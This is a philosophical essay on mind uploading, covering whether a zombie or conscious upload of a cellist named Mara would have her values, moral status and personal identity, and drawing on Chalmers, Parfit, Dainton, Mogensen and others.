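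Before Mary sees any colours, she can think about the experience of red as the quality that ripe tomatoes usually cause in people. Chalmers calls this a relational concept, because it picks out the quality through its relation to something else. When she first sees a tomato in colour, she can think of the quality directly, as *this*, which Chalmers calls a pure phenomenal concept. It must differ from the relational concept, because she learns something when she discovers that the quality tomatoes cause in people is *this* one.

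Chalmers then imagines Inverted Mary, who is physically and functionally identical to Mary but sees what we call green where Mary sees red. When Inverted Mary sees a tomato, she forms a different pure concept from Mary's and so learns something different. If this is right, functional organisation does not determine everything a person believes. Chalmers proposes that people form these concepts by attending to an experience, whose quality becomes part of the concept. People can use the concepts in desires as well as beliefs, so Mary can now want more experiences like *this*.

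If this account is right, the upload could not form a pure concept of pain or of the sound of a cello, because it would have no experience to attend to. Like Mary before she saw colours, it could still use relational concepts. If by "pain" it means the quality that injuries usually cause in people, it would be talking about real pain, which it never has, and the table would be correct. But if it means the quality that injuries cause in the upload itself, there is no such quality, and it is unclear what its wish to avoid pain would be about. Unlike Mary, who knew there was something she had not yet experienced, the upload would be convinced that it had already experienced everything it talked about.

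The upload might instead inherit its concept from Mara. Its memories of pain come from her illness, and a word can go on referring to something through a chain of causes, just as people today can talk about Bach without having met him. So the upload's word "pain" would plausibly refer to what Mara felt. But on Chalmers's account, Mara's concept contains the quality itself, and a causal chain would only connect the upload's concept to that quality. Their desires would then differ slightly, because Mara wanted to have *that* experience again, while the upload would want whatever experience she had.

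All of this depends on what Chalmers calls phenomenal realism, the view that truths about experience do not follow by reasoning alone from truths about physics and function. Some physicalists accept this but argue that our special concepts of experience can explain why it seems to be something beyond the physical. Carruthers and Veillet defend this idea in *The Phenomenal Concept Strategy*, a reply to Chalmers's later criticism. Physicalists often compare these concepts to a birdwatcher's ability to recognise a call without being able to describe it. If a concept of this kind refers to whatever state sets off the recognition, then the upload's word "pain" refers to a state of its own circuits. The upload would really be in that state when it touched the stove, and could avoid it by moving its hand. Its wish to avoid "pain" would then be about a real state, though that state would not be pain.

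Illusionists hold that no one has qualia as philosophers describe them, so they reject the idea that the upload lacks something Mara had. When Mara loved hearing Bach, she attended to the music, was moved by it, remembered other performances and wanted it to continue. If hearing Bach was nothing more than this, a functional duplicate hears it too, and its wish is fulfilled whenever Mara's would have been. An illusionist could instead take the bleaker view that Mara wanted the qualia themselves. Her wish would then have gone unfulfilled all her life, like a wish to please a god who does not exist, and the upload's would go unfulfilled for the same reason.

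On either version of illusionism, Mara and her upload are in the same position. This should reassure her only if the company has made a true functional duplicate, because a compressed program might not reproduce her attention, memory and desires. If she accepts illusionism, she has no reason to fear that a functional duplicate would lose the music, but she must also give up the belief that there was more to the music than the duplicate could have.

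### How the values could change later

When the upload first runs, it has Mara's dispositions. It will change as it gets older, as Mara would have, but it may also change because of what it learns about itself. It will remember agreeing to be uploaded, so it will probably realise quickly what it is. Suppose it then reads about theories on which a digital upload has no experience and becomes convinced that one is true.

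The upload might never become convinced that it was not conscious. It would start with Mara's certainty that she was conscious, and Shanahan expected his simulated Tononi to give up its theory before it gave up that certainty. But people do sometimes accept arguments against what seems obvious to them, and Mara may have been such a person. If so, the upload's denial that it was conscious would not reveal a fault in the scan, as a denial in its first few minutes might. The upload would be responding to evidence about its own construction as Mara would have responded to similar evidence about hers. It would accept the theory only because of the argument, not because it had noticed that experience was missing.

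Its choices could then change greatly even if its values did not. It would conclude that it had not heard any music since the upload. If it still cared about hearing Bach, it might look for a way to regain experience, on different hardware or in a biological brain. If that was impossible, it might stop going to concerts and buy tickets for Mara's brother, who could hear the music. It might also decide that its apparent pains were no reason to cancel a visit. These choices would look strange to anyone who had known Mara, but they would follow from her priorities and the copy's new belief that it had no experience.

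Knowing the theory would not remove its reactions. People can flinch at a spider they know is harmless, and the upload would still pull back from the stove and say that a wrong note had made it wince. Its habits would conflict with its deliberate plans, and it might try to end the conflict by asking the company to delete its dispositions to avoid pain, which it would regard as a waste of time. The deletion would change its values as well as its choices, and the upload would no longer be a functional duplicate of Mara.

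Alternatively, the upload might change what it cared about. If it decided that it had never experienced hearing Bach, it could still value the state its circuits entered when the music played, and want that state to continue. It might come to think that people overvalue experience, as someone who loses a religious faith may come to value the services for their own sake. Mara would have had no reason to make that change, because she did experience the music. From then on, the upload would use her words for something she had not valued.

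If the theory was false and the upload was conscious, these changes would be serious mistakes, because the upload would have given up music it could really hear and ignored pain it really felt. Its original habits might then be a better guide to what mattered to Mara than its revised opinions.

A zombie upload of Mara could keep her brother fed and housed, and on a reasonable view of valuing, it would do so because it valued his welfare. But unless the illusionists are right, it could not experience the suites on her behalf, and her brother could not tell this from anything it said.

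## Whether anything could be good or bad for such a copy

The philosopher Charles Siewert imagined a choice between continuing an ordinary life and becoming a zombie that behaves exactly the same way. He thought becoming the zombie would be little better than death. Most people would probably refuse the change even for a large reward, and Mara might turn down the company's offer if she knew her upload would lack experience.

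Her refusal would show how much she values experience, but not whether anything could be good or bad for the upload once it was running. Philosophers call a being a welfare subject if its life can go better or worse for it, and say it has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake. Mara's cello is not a welfare subject and has no moral status, so smashing it would be wrong only because of what it means to people. If the same is true of her upload, the company could delete it without wronging it, although doing so might still wrong her brother.

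### What a zombie's life is worth to the zombie

Neil Levy thinks Siewert undervalues the zombie's life. In *The value of consciousness* (2014), he argues that functional and representational properties explain much of what matters about people, and that a being might have these properties without experience. A zombie would still favour some outcomes over others, so events could advance or frustrate its interests.

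Levy points out that two of the three main theories of welfare do not obviously exclude zombies. Desire theorists think a life goes well if the person gets what they want. Objective-list theorists think it goes well if it contains certain goods, such as knowledge, friendship and achievement. If Mara's upload has desires, which some philosophers deny, it can want her brother to recover from an illness, and it gets what it wants if he does. It can also learn a new suite and keep up her friendships.

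Hedonists, who hold that only pleasure and pain affect welfare, seem committed to saying that nothing can be good or bad for a zombie, but Levy questions this. The psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi found that people often report being happiest when a difficult task absorbs them so much that they lose awareness of themselves. Levy takes this as a sign that happiness may need little or no experience. The evidence is weak, because a cellist who forgets herself while playing still hears the music. Levy's case that things can be good or bad for zombies is much stronger if hedonism is false.

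In *The Value of Consciousness to the One Who Has It*, by contrast, Kriegel finds it intuitively compelling that a zombie's life has no significance for the zombie. He imagines God telling you that you will become a zombie tomorrow, but will then live for 900 years, grow enormously rich and achieve many of your life's goals. Kriegel expects that you would find little comfort in this if you cared only about your own wellbeing. The devil then threatens to destroy the zombie after a week or two and replace it with an exact replica. Kriegel predicts that you would not waste any of your last conscious day trying to prevent this.

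Kriegel accepts that a zombie who exercises may fare better than one who smokes, much as a flower fares better in the sun and a corkscrew fares worse if it rusts. But he thinks none of this is good or bad for any of the three in the sense in which people want their own lives to go well.

Kriegel offers these stories only to illustrate his intuition. They would be poor proof of it, because the person judging the zombie's future is conscious and wants experiences. Mara would also be dismayed to learn that she was about to lose her memories and become a cheerful stranger who hated music, but the stranger's life could still go well for the stranger. Levy (2024), in *Consciousness ain't all that*, complains that many accounts of why experience matters morally assume what they set out to show, and the complaint seems fair here.

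Anyone who claims that a zombie could not have a good life also has to explain why. This would be easy if only experiences made a life better or worse, but Kriegel himself doubts that. He compares Shakespeare, who writes one great play after another, with a contented Sisyphus, who finds pushing a rock up an endless hill just as fulfilling. Kriegel thinks Shakespeare has the better life, although their experiences are equally good. If real achievement can improve a life in addition to how it feels, we need an explanation of why it could not improve a zombie's.

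### The zombie trolley problem

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers describes a runaway trolley that can take one of two tracks, one with a conscious human on it and the other with five zombies. You have to choose the track, ignoring any effects on other people. Chalmers has a reasonably strong intuition that you should save the human, and his intuition is stronger if there is only one zombie.

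These judgments suggest that zombies matter less than conscious people, but they leave open whether zombies matter at all. Chalmers imagines having to choose between killing one conscious chicken and killing a planet of humanlike zombies. His intuitions are unclear, but in practice he would kill the chicken. One reason is that he might be wrong about zombies, and even one chance in a thousand that a zombie matters as much as a chicken would make it reasonable to save a thousand zombies instead of the chicken. Another is that zombies may be intelligent, rational and able to act on plans, which might give them some moral status without experience.

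The company's decision about Mara's upload would usually be easier than any of these, because it would rarely have to choose between deleting the upload and killing somebody. The company might only want to save on electricity, and an upload that mattered much less than a person could still matter more than those savings.

### Vulcans

Many philosophers, including Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer, have thought that experiences matter morally only if they have valence, meaning that they feel good or bad. Chalmers rejects this view with the example of philosophical Vulcans, who see, hear and consciously think but never feel pleasure, pain, happiness or sorrow. Mr Spock of *Star Trek* inspired the name, but he has some emotions. No known human lacks all these feelings either. Jo Cameron, a Scottish woman, feels no physical pain and little or no fear, anxiety or sadness, but she has plenty of positive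 experiences.

Vulcans can have projects. One might want to advance science or help its family because it judges these things important, though success will bring it no joy. Chalmers asks whether it would be acceptable to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive, and answers that this would be monstrous. In his view, killing a Vulcan is about as bad as killing a human.

Chalmers adds an argument about people whose feelings are very faint. If they matter as much as anyone else, it is hard to see why removing the last trace of feeling should make an enormous moral difference. If they matter only a fraction as much, people with a narrow emotional range are worth less than passionate people, which he also finds monstrous.

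He is therefore tentatively drawn to the view that any kind of experience is enough for some moral status, and conscious thought is enough for the full status humans have. He is also inclined to think that a being without experience has no moral status, because things can be meaningful only to a conscious being. On this view, friendship and knowledge may be valuable for more than how they feel, but only to someone who has experiences.

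If emotions depend on bodily signals that its engineers left out, an upload could experience sights, sounds and thoughts but have no feelings. It might then resemble a Vulcan more than a zombie. Chalmers would say that the company must treat such an upload much like a person.

### Why zombies and Vulcans may stand or fall together

In *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, Smithies agrees with Chalmers about zombies but not about Vulcans. He first questions the intuition that killing Vulcans is wrong. Destroying a rainforest to shorten a journey would also be monstrous, but we can explain this by saying that the forest matters to beings with moral status. The same might be true of Vulcans. Chalmers replies that killing a Vulcan would be just as bad if it never affected anyone else, and that his intuition is that Vulcans matter in the way humans do.

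Smithies also describes the Blob, a creature that drifts along the ocean floor and has simple sensations and thoughts. It may notice that something is red, but it is indifferent to red things and to its own survival. Moving red objects towards it does it no good, and Smithies thinks that destroying it does it no harm. Lee (2018) similarly argues in *Is consciousness intrinsically valuable?* that consciousness as such has neither positive nor negative value. Chalmers is unsure whether a Blob with only sensations would matter, but thinks that one able to think consciously would.

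Smithies's main objection concerns explanation. Suppose that every experience is good for whoever has it. That would make all conscious beings welfare subjects, but it would not exclude beings who had no experience and enjoyed some other good, such as achievement. To exclude them, Smithies argues roughly as follows:

1. Nothing can be good or bad for a being that wants nothing for its own sake.
2. Wanting something for its own sake gives a being a reason that makes pursuing it sensible.
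3. A desire can give such a reason only by disposing the being to feel positively or negatively about its object.
4. So nothing can be good or bad for a being that cannot feel positively or negatively about anything.

Smithies supports the third premise with Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. The man does not want music or news, gets no pleasure from doing it and sees no point in it. His disposition explains why he presses the button, but gives him no reason to press it. Smithies thinks the man lacks any feeling of attraction to turning on radios. Vulcans and zombies have no such feelings about anything. If motivation without feeling were enough for desire, Vulcans would have desires, but so would zombies.

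On this view, Mara's upload has no more reason to visit her brother than the man has to turn on radios. But the comparison leaves out that the upload can explain why her brother's health matters, weigh a visit against other commitments and change its plans if he prefers to be alone. Chalmers defends Vulcans in the same way, arguing that their judgment that a goal is important can make it sensible to pursue. Smithies answers that such a judgment needs its own justification and can only pass that justification on. But as Chalmers says, beliefs about mathematics face the same problem, and few people conclude that only feelings can justify them.

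Chalmers seems to have the stronger argument here, but his reply makes it harder for him to exclude zombies from moral status. Mara's upload makes the same apparent judgments as a Vulcan who shared her goals. Chalmers is willing to suppose that zombies have desires of this kind, and says only that he lacks the intuition that these desires give a zombie moral status, as they do for a Vulcan.

Joshua Shepherd thinks this gives us reason to question whether moral importance requires consciousness at all. He asks what experience contributes to a Vulcan's moral importance, and the most promising answer he finds is that it puts the Vulcan in direct contact with valuable things. But most of a Vulcan's experiences, such as feeling a slight breeze on the arm, seem to have little value, and much of what is valuable lies outside its experience. Knowledge is also a kind of contact with valuable things,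 and Shepherd thinks a zombie could know that a painting is beautiful or that a sacrifice is noble.

Luke Roelofs suggests that empathy with zombies is always a mistake, because they claim feelings they don't have. Shepherd responds by imagining zombies who make no such claims and appeal only to their goals and plans. He finds no good reason to respect a Vulcan's plans but not a zombie's. Still, he considers the question open and sees some force in the opposite view, that neither Vulcans nor zombies have anything at stake.

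Smithies and Shepherd therefore both find the two cases hard to separate, but Smithies concludes that neither being has moral status, while Shepherd is tempted to think that both do. Someone could still separate them by pointing out that a Vulcan has conscious experience, even if none of it feels good. That difference is real, but whether it matters morally is the question in dispute.

### Respect for a being that nobody can benefit

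In *Once More, Without Feeling*, Mogensen (2025) denies that moral status depends on welfare, which the debate so far has mostly assumed. He adopts Quinn's distinction between duties to promote others' welfare and duties to respect their authority over their own lives. The second kind of duty makes it wrong, for example, to slip meat into a vegan housemate's stew, even if the protein would do him good and he will never find out.

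Mogensen then describes an agent he calls Artemis, who might be an alien or a robot. She is autonomous because she reflects on what to do, forms reasonably accurate judgments about what is worthwhile, acts on them and has not been manipulated. But she feels no pleasure or pain and has no emotions or moods. Mogensen argues that a life can go well only for a being with such states, since what is good for someone must evoke some feeling in them. If so, nobody can benefit or harm Artemis. He thinks people can still wrong her by interfering with her choices.

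He finds support in the ethics of killing. It seems about as wrong to kill a depressed person as a happy one, or an old person as a young one, although death deprives them of very different amounts of welfare. A plausible explanation is that killing a person against their will violates their autonomy. This would also explain why it seems wrong to kill Vulcans to give hamsters treats, even if Vulcans are not welfare subjects.

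Mara's upload seems to meet most of Mogensen's conditions. It reflects on her brother's needs, corrects its mistakes and acts on its conclusions. But some philosophers say that values imposed by a process outside an agent's control can undermine autonomy, and technicians gave the upload all its values by copying them. A defender of the upload's autonomy could reply that Mara formed those values freely and that faithful copying preserves their history, but this would not cover values that the company had edited.

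The most serious difficulty is that autonomy may require experience. An autonomous agent must be rational, and Mogensen is inclined to think that beliefs are ultimately justified by conscious states in which something seems true. People with blindsight, for example, can reliably detect objects in part of their visual field without consciously seeing them, but they do not seem justified in believing that the objects are there. If the upload's perception is like this, it is not rational in the required sense and so is not autonomous.

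Blindsight does not isolate the effect of experience, because people with blindsight typically have to guess when prompted and cannot use the information as they use normal sight. The upload would recognise Mara's brother across a room, check that it was not mistaken and remember what he was wearing. Blindsight therefore gives us little reason to deny that the upload's beliefs are justified, although someone who thinks all justification depends on experience will still deny it.

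Another possibility is that a zombie can be autonomous, but only a conscious being's autonomy deserves respect. Mogensen worries that this view resembles prejudice, because it treats the same interference as wrong when done to one group and harmless when done to another. Someone who shares Chalmers's intuition about zombies can reply that experience is not an arbitrary difference. Mogensen leaves the relationship between autonomy and experience open, so his argument shows at most that the upload's inability to feel pleasure or pain would not be enough to deny it moral status.

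### An ethics that does not depend on experience

Kammerer raises a more sweeping challenge in *Ethics without sentience. Facing up to the probable insignificance of phenomenal consciousness*. He starts from materialism (also called physicalism). Because experience does not seem to be an ordinary material process, he argues, materialists must say either that it does not exist, as illusionists do, or that it is very different from how it seems. If experience doesn't exist, it cannot give Mara a moral status that her upload lacks.

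Kammerer has two arguments that conscious experience would not have special importance even if it existed. One is that the word "experience" may not refer to anything precise enough to have that importance. For a materialist, it refers to whichever material process goes with our judgments about what we are experiencing. In humans, a neural process and a functional process may both fit this description. Mara's upload has the functional process without the neural one, so there may be no fact about whether it has experience. Kammerer thinks moral status should not depend on an arbitrary choice about how to use a word.

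Kammerer's other argument is about how we know that pain is bad. When we attend to a pain, its badness seems obvious, and much more certain than most moral beliefs. But if attending to a pain misleads us about what it is, we have less reason to trust our impression that it is bad. A materialist can answer that people may know something important about a thing while misunderstanding its nature, as they knew that water relieves thirst before they knew what it was made of. Kammerer's worry is harder to dismiss if the supposed badness lies in the quality that people misunderstand.

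Kammerer proposes basing ethics on desires, defined by their role in a creature's mind. Pain is then bad because the creature wants it to stop. On this view, if Mara's upload touches a hot stove, wants the resulting state to end and cannot end it, something bad happens to it even though it feels nothing.

But desires may face the same two problems. They come in many forms and degrees, from a bacterium moving towards food to a sister planning her brother's care, and it is unclear where desire begins. Our own desires also seem to matter partly because of how it feels to have them. Kammerer accepts the first point and suggests that moral importance comes in degrees too. But his opponents could say the same about experience, and it would then be unclear why desire should replace it. Leonard Dung has defended the moral importance of experience against Kammerer, who replied in *Sentientism still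 under threat* (2024). Dualists can reject Kammerer's argument at the start because they don't accept materialism.

### Deletions and promises

Suppose that the company wants to delete Mara's upload, which asks to be left running. Suppose also that somebody has promised the upload to bring her brother food while it is under repair. If the upload is a zombie, the different views have these consequences:

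| View | Would deleting it wrong it? | Would keeping the promise benefit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Kriegel and Smithies | No | No |
| Chalmers | Probably not, but he is unsure | Probably not, except perhaps in a lesser sense |
| Shepherd's case for zombies | Yes, because it knows what is valuable and has plans | Not necessarily |
| Mogensen | Yes, if it can be autonomous without experience | Only if it has emotions or similar states |
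| Levy and Kammerer | Probably, because it wants to continue | Yes, if satisfying its desires is good for it |

The answers would change if the promise were to take the upload to a Bach concert, because going would not fulfill its wish to hear the music. Mogensen's view allows that breaking either promise might show a lack of respect, but it gives people less reason to offer the upload help in the first place. He points out that someone who asks for money to buy food has a claim on us that someone who asks for money to give to a church does not, because only the food serves a basic need of the person asking.

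Even if the upload has no moral status, the company may have duties concerning it. The company may have promised Mara to keep the upload running for as long as her brother needs it, and he may be relying on that promise. A hedonist will say that breaking the promise cannot harm Mara if she is dead, since she will never feel anything again, but many people think a promise to a dying person is still binding. If the upload is Mara, however, there is no dead original the company could owe a separate duty to.

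What the company should do depends on whom it has duties to. If its duties are only to Mara and her brother, her instructions and his needs determine what it should do. The upload could not release the company from its promise, and if it asked to move to another city or to be switched off, its request would count only as evidence of what Mara would have wanted. If the upload has moral status of its own, the company must also consider what the upload wants now, even if Mara would have disagreed.

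Proof that the upload could not suffer would therefore remove one important reason to treat it well, but would not entitle the company to delete it like an old file. The arguments that a being without experience can have moral status are too uncertain to show that deletion would wrong the upload, but the case against them rests largely on intuitions that not all philosophers share.

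## Whether such a copy would continue the person

What the company owes Mara's upload depends partly on whether the upload is Mara. If it is, she has survived her illness and still owns her cello. Otherwise, she died when the technicians scanned her brain, and the upload has at most taken over her affairs.

A company that promises "faithful continuation" might mean any of three things. The upload might be Mara, the same person in a new body. Even if it isn't strictly the same person, it might give her what matters in survival, meaning whatever makes it reasonable for people to look forward to their own future or dread it. Or it might only carry out her projects, as an executor carries out a will. An executor need not resemble the dead person, so a zombie upload could do that job well by looking after her brother, whether or not it really valued his welfare.

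An upload could be exactly like Mara without being Mara. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. Either could die while the other lived on. The two have the same functional organisation but are different people, so personal identity is not an organisational invariant. His replacement argument therefore doesn't show that Mara would survive uploading, even if it shows that her upload would be conscious.

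### Psychological continuity

Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) has shaped most of the later debate. Parfit describes direct psychological connections between a person at different times, such as remembering what she did, acting on an intention she formed, or keeping a belief or character trait. These connections fade over a long life. In an old example from Thomas Reid, a young officer who captures a flag remembers being beaten at school. Later, as a general, he remembers capturing the flag but has forgotten the beating. No memory connects the general directly with the schoolboy, but a chain of overlapping memories connects them through the officer. Parfit defines psychological continuity as overlapping chains of strong connections.

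Parfit held that psychological continuity matters whatever causes it. Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, calls this the wide view. On the narrow view, which Weber considers the closest to a standard view, a continuing brain must carry the mental states forward. The two views differ on an imaginary teletransporter that scans a traveller, destroys her body and builds a replica from new matter. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 38 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives, and 31 per cent the view that she dies. Among those who favoured a psychological theory of identity, the figures were 67 and 22 per cent.

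On the wide view, a conscious upload would continue Mara. We have to check each kind of connection to see whether a zombie upload would too.

Memory is the hardest case. Parfit used a notion of quasi-memory, which doesn't assume that the person remembering is the person who had the experience. Somebody quasi-remembers an experience if they seem to remember having it, somebody did have it, and the apparent memory depends on that experience in the right way. Mara experienced her first concert, and the upload's record of it comes from her experience through the scan. Whether the upload also "seems to remember" the concert depends on what seeming to remember involves. The upload can describe the hall, and its record of a slip in the second movement still makes it practise that passage. But without conscious experience, it can't relive the evening.

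Gottlieb (2021), in *Persistence Without Personhood*, gives a reason not to require reliving. Your memory of your tenth birthday party doesn't vanish when you fall asleep or think about something else, so it must be a lasting state and not an experience. Gottlieb allows that having the memory may involve being able to relive the party, but doesn't count the reliving itself as part of what makes someone the same person over time. This only partly helps the upload, which can never relive the party as a sleeper can after waking.

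The upload's memories of events after the scan are less accurate. If it goes to a concert a year later, it will have an accurate record of who played, but its apparent memory of hearing the music will be false because it had no conscious experience of the music.

The other connections are easier to preserve. Mara's intention to ring her brother on Sunday leads the upload to ring him then. The upload keeps her beliefs about his diet and the fingering of the sarabande, although her true belief that she is conscious becomes false. It is as stubborn and as quick to worry as she was, if those traits are dispositions to act and think. Someone who holds that thoughts need experience to be about anything will deny that the upload has intentions or beliefs. But if these states are defined by what they do, the zombie upload has nearly as much psychological continuity with Mara as a conscious upload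 would.

### Phenomenal continuity

Chalmers suggests that the capacity for consciousness is essential to a person, and that losing it would, in a sense that matters, end the person's existence. If only an upload without that capacity were left of him, he would arguably not exist at all, or would have at best "a sort of zombified existence".

Theories of phenomenal continuity explain why that might be so. Dainton and Bayne, in *Consciousness as a guide to personal persistence*, base identity over time on relations between experiences rather than relations between memories, beliefs and intentions. While Mara listens to a phrase of Bach, each moment of hearing runs into the next. It is hard to imagine this stream of experience continuing without her, even if somebody changed her memories while she listened. Dainton, in *The Phenomenal Self*, argues that we can easily imagine surviving the most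 dramatic psychological changes, provided the stream isn't broken. The book's reviewer in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* thought that dropping psychological continuity altogether might take the search for the self too far.

Gottlieb describes one of the cases behind the theory. A machine copies your memories, beliefs and character into Smith's brain, and Smith's into yours, while each stream of consciousness continues in the brain where it began. Dainton and Bayne say that you stay with your stream and end up with Smith's memories. Severe dementia is a more realistic case. It can destroy most of a person's memories and plans, yet most people think they themselves could develop it, and they care how the nurses would treat them.

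The obvious difficulty is that if identity required unbroken experience, Mara would cease to exist whenever she slept without dreaming. The philosopher Galen Strawson accepts a conclusion of this kind, but few others do. Johan Gustafsson suggests that the last experience before sleep and the first one afterwards may be directly joined, though his evidence is a handful of introspective reports. Dainton appeals instead to the capacity for experience. Mara's sleeping brain could still produce experiences if something roused it. On his account, a person lasts as long as an unbroken chain of such capacities does, and two capacities belong to the same person if their experiences would have formed one stream if both had been active.

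A zombie upload has no experiences and no capacity for any, so on this theory it can't be Mara, however much it remembers. In *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, Brown (2024) considers the objection that people remain themselves while asleep or in a coma, so an upload might not need consciousness to be the same person. Brown replies that such survival would lack what makes survival worthwhile, and that the upload might not be a person at all. Dainton's theory allows a more direct reply, since a sleeper can wake up and so still has the capacity for experience. This reply works less well for a patient whose brain has temporarily lost even that capacity, or for an upload that is a zombie only for a time.

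Even if a continuing stream of experience is enough for Mara to exist, it may not be enough to give her what matters. Gottlieb assumes that we are essentially subjects of experience, and so cannot survive becoming zombies. He imagines a man, John, who dies and wakes in an afterlife with only his stream of experience intact. John sees sunsets and tastes lobster on a luxury cruise, but he can't notice, remember or want any of this, because none of his experiences reaches the parts of his mind that form beliefs and desires. Gottlieb compares these experiences to the sound of a drill outside during an absorbing conversation, before anyone has noticed it. He argues that John, before his death, would have no reason to care what happened to this later self.

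Gottlieb is probably right that such a life would offer John little to look forward to. His claim that John need not fear pain in it is harder to accept. He argues that a pain may hurt only if the sufferer wants it to stop, and John has lost the ability to want anything. But this theory of pain is disputed, and if it is false, John has good reason to be afraid.

### Living bodies, rival candidates and further facts

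Animalists base identity on biology rather than experience or psychology. They hold that each of us is a human animal and lasts as long as that animal lives. The scan kills the animal, so on this view Mara dies, whether or not the upload is conscious. *Personal Identity and the Self* presents the classic challenge to animalism: it seems that a person could survive having her brain transplanted into another body, but no animal could. Some animalists reply that the animal goes where its brain goes, because the brain sustains the capacities that matter most to its kind.

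On the more common version, the brain is just another organ. Weber points out that a person could then survive the gradual replacement of her brain by chips, because the rest of the organism would stay alive. If the chips supported no experience, Mara would, on this view, survive the operation as a functional zombie. Animalism would still deny that the upload the company is selling is Mara.

Under Robert Nozick's closest-continuer theory, a person survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her, provided that the relation is close enough. Brown defends this theory and concludes that people could survive destructive uploading. The theory doesn't settle whether a person could survive as a zombie, because that depends on what counts as closeness. Mara's zombie upload might be close enough if memory and character count most, but not if the capacity for experience is required.

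Some philosophers believe instead that identity is a further fact beyond all physical and psychological continuity. The usual example is a soul. Mara could not learn where her soul had gone from a complete description of the scan and the upload. Brown argues that combining souls with uploading requires implausible assumptions about how a soul could move from one object to another. If the soul is what has a person's experiences, a zombie upload would evidently not have Mara's soul.

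### Doubts that apply even to a conscious upload

If the upload is conscious, the simplest objection from phenomenal continuity no longer applies, because there is a stream of experience after the scan. But that stream may not be Mara's. While the scan is only stored data, nothing has the capacity to produce her experiences. Under Dainton's theory, she could survive having the neurons that produce experience replaced step by step, even very quickly, but not having them destroyed and a copy built afterwards. Jeff McMahan, who holds a related view, thinks the replacement would have to be slow.

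Chalmers sets out a more general argument for pessimism. Suppose that technicians scan a man called Dave without harming him and start an upload. There are now two conscious beings, BioDave, who has the original brain, and DigiDave. It seems natural to say that BioDave is Dave, and that Dave's house and friends are BioDave's. Then:

1. In nondestructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in nondestructive uploading, he is not Dave in destructive uploading either.
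3. So in destructive uploading, DigiDave is not Dave.

The second premise is plausible because DigiDave is the same in both cases, which differ only in what happens to the brain on the operating table.

A closest-continuer theorist can reject that premise. While BioDave exists, he is Dave's closest continuer, but if the technicians destroy him, DigiDave becomes the closest continuer. Whether DigiDave is Dave would then depend on what happens to somebody else, perhaps in another building. A commentator on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies considers this a sign of how odd the theory is.

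An optimist could instead reject the first premise and say that DigiDave is Dave even while BioDave is alive. But BioDave has at least as good a claim to be Dave, so both would be Dave and therefore the same person. That is hard to believe once they are in different places and different physical states.

The remaining reply, which Chalmers thinks is the optimist's best, comes from Parfit. In Parfit's example, surgeons move the two halves of a brain into separate bodies, and both resulting people remember the original life. They can't both be identical to the original person, because they are not identical to each other. Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is psychological continuity, which he called relation R, rather than identity, and both people have this continuity with the original. Dave might similarly survive in two branches without being identical to either. The IEET commentary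 finds this a stretch, since BioDave looks like Dave with a new name rather than a new branch. Wiley (2023), in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness*, disputes the assumption behind that reaction, that the original stream must stay with the original body.

If Parfit's reply is right, a conscious upload could give Mara what matters even if it wasn't the same person as her. The reply would still leave practical questions open. If the company scanned her without killing her, she and the upload would both remember promising to look after her brother, and both would have some claim to the cello.

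### Whether gradual replacement is safer

Chalmers balances his pessimistic argument with an optimistic one, in which surgeons replace 1 per cent of Dave's brain with silicon each month for 100 months. The person after the first month still seems to be Dave, and no later month seems to turn him into somebody else. If each month's person is the same as the previous month's, the fully silicon person is Dave. Anyone who disagrees has to say that one replacement killed him. As in the argument about experience, surgeons could make the steps smaller until the fatal one was a single neuron, and people survive losing single neurons all the time.

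A pessimist can say that survival comes in degrees, so that Dave is gradually dying throughout. Chalmers replies that the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains might then be killing us too. In his stronger version of the argument, Dave stays awake. If his consciousness continues from each moment to the next, it forms a single stream from beginning to end, and the original person therefore survives. This version depends on the chips supporting experience. If they don't, Dave's stream ends somewhere along the way, and the argument doesn't show that he survives.

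Chalmers then imagines the surgery taking hours, minutes and finally seconds instead of years. If Dave survives each of these versions, it is hard to see why he would die when surgeons replace everything at once. Chalmers leans towards optimism about instant destructive uploading but would hesitate before trying it. He is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading, and he would be happy to undergo it himself.

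Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider are pessimistic about both methods. They think of a person as an underlying thing that has mental properties and ask how that thing could get from a brain to a computer. *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (Wiley and Koene, 2016) quotes a passage in which they object that the person would have to move instantaneously and skip the space in between, whereas "it is not as though the person moves, little by little, to the computer". In their later reply to Chalmers, they say that gradual uploading raises exactly the same issues and so isn't safe either.

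Wiley and Koene agree that a person would survive either both methods or neither, but think that people could survive both. To compare the methods fairly, they assume that both produce artificial brains that are identical down to the last atom. They connect the methods through a third procedure, in which artificial neurons replace all the biological ones at the same instant.

Wiley and Koene first compare instant replacement with scan-and-copy, which may put the new brain across the room or further away. Even a replacement made inside the skull moves each neuron's function to a device some 10 to 100 microns away. If a person survives a move of microns but not one of metres, then either survival ends suddenly at some distance, or there is a range of distances over which the new brain contains a mixture of the old person and a new one. Wiley and Koene see no reason to accept either idea. They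 also say that billions of tiny moves total hundreds or thousands of kilometres, but this adds little to their argument, since no single thing travels that far.

Wiley and Koene's second step compares instant with slow replacement of neurons. Even a slow procedure lasting 100 days would have to replace about 10,000 neurons every second. They ask how the speed could determine who wakes up when the finished brain is the same. Again, they see no reason to believe in a critical speed or a mixture of two people. Wiley (2019), in *The Stream of Consciousness and Personal Identity*, also addresses the objection that scan-and-copy loses the person by interrupting her stream of consciousness.

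Weber answers that speed does matter for ordinary objects. A car survives if mechanics replace its parts over many years, but if they throw every part away and assemble the same model from new ones, the owner has a different car. Weber explains this by immanent causation, in which a thing's earlier states cause its own later states. Suppose an object has 100 parts, and a new part needs three units of time to become an established part of the whole. If mechanics replace one part per unit, then after ten units 97 of the parts responsible for the object's next state are established. If they replace five per unit, 85 are established, and if they replace ten, 70 are. If they replace every part at once, none are established, and the old object has not caused the new one's state in the required way.

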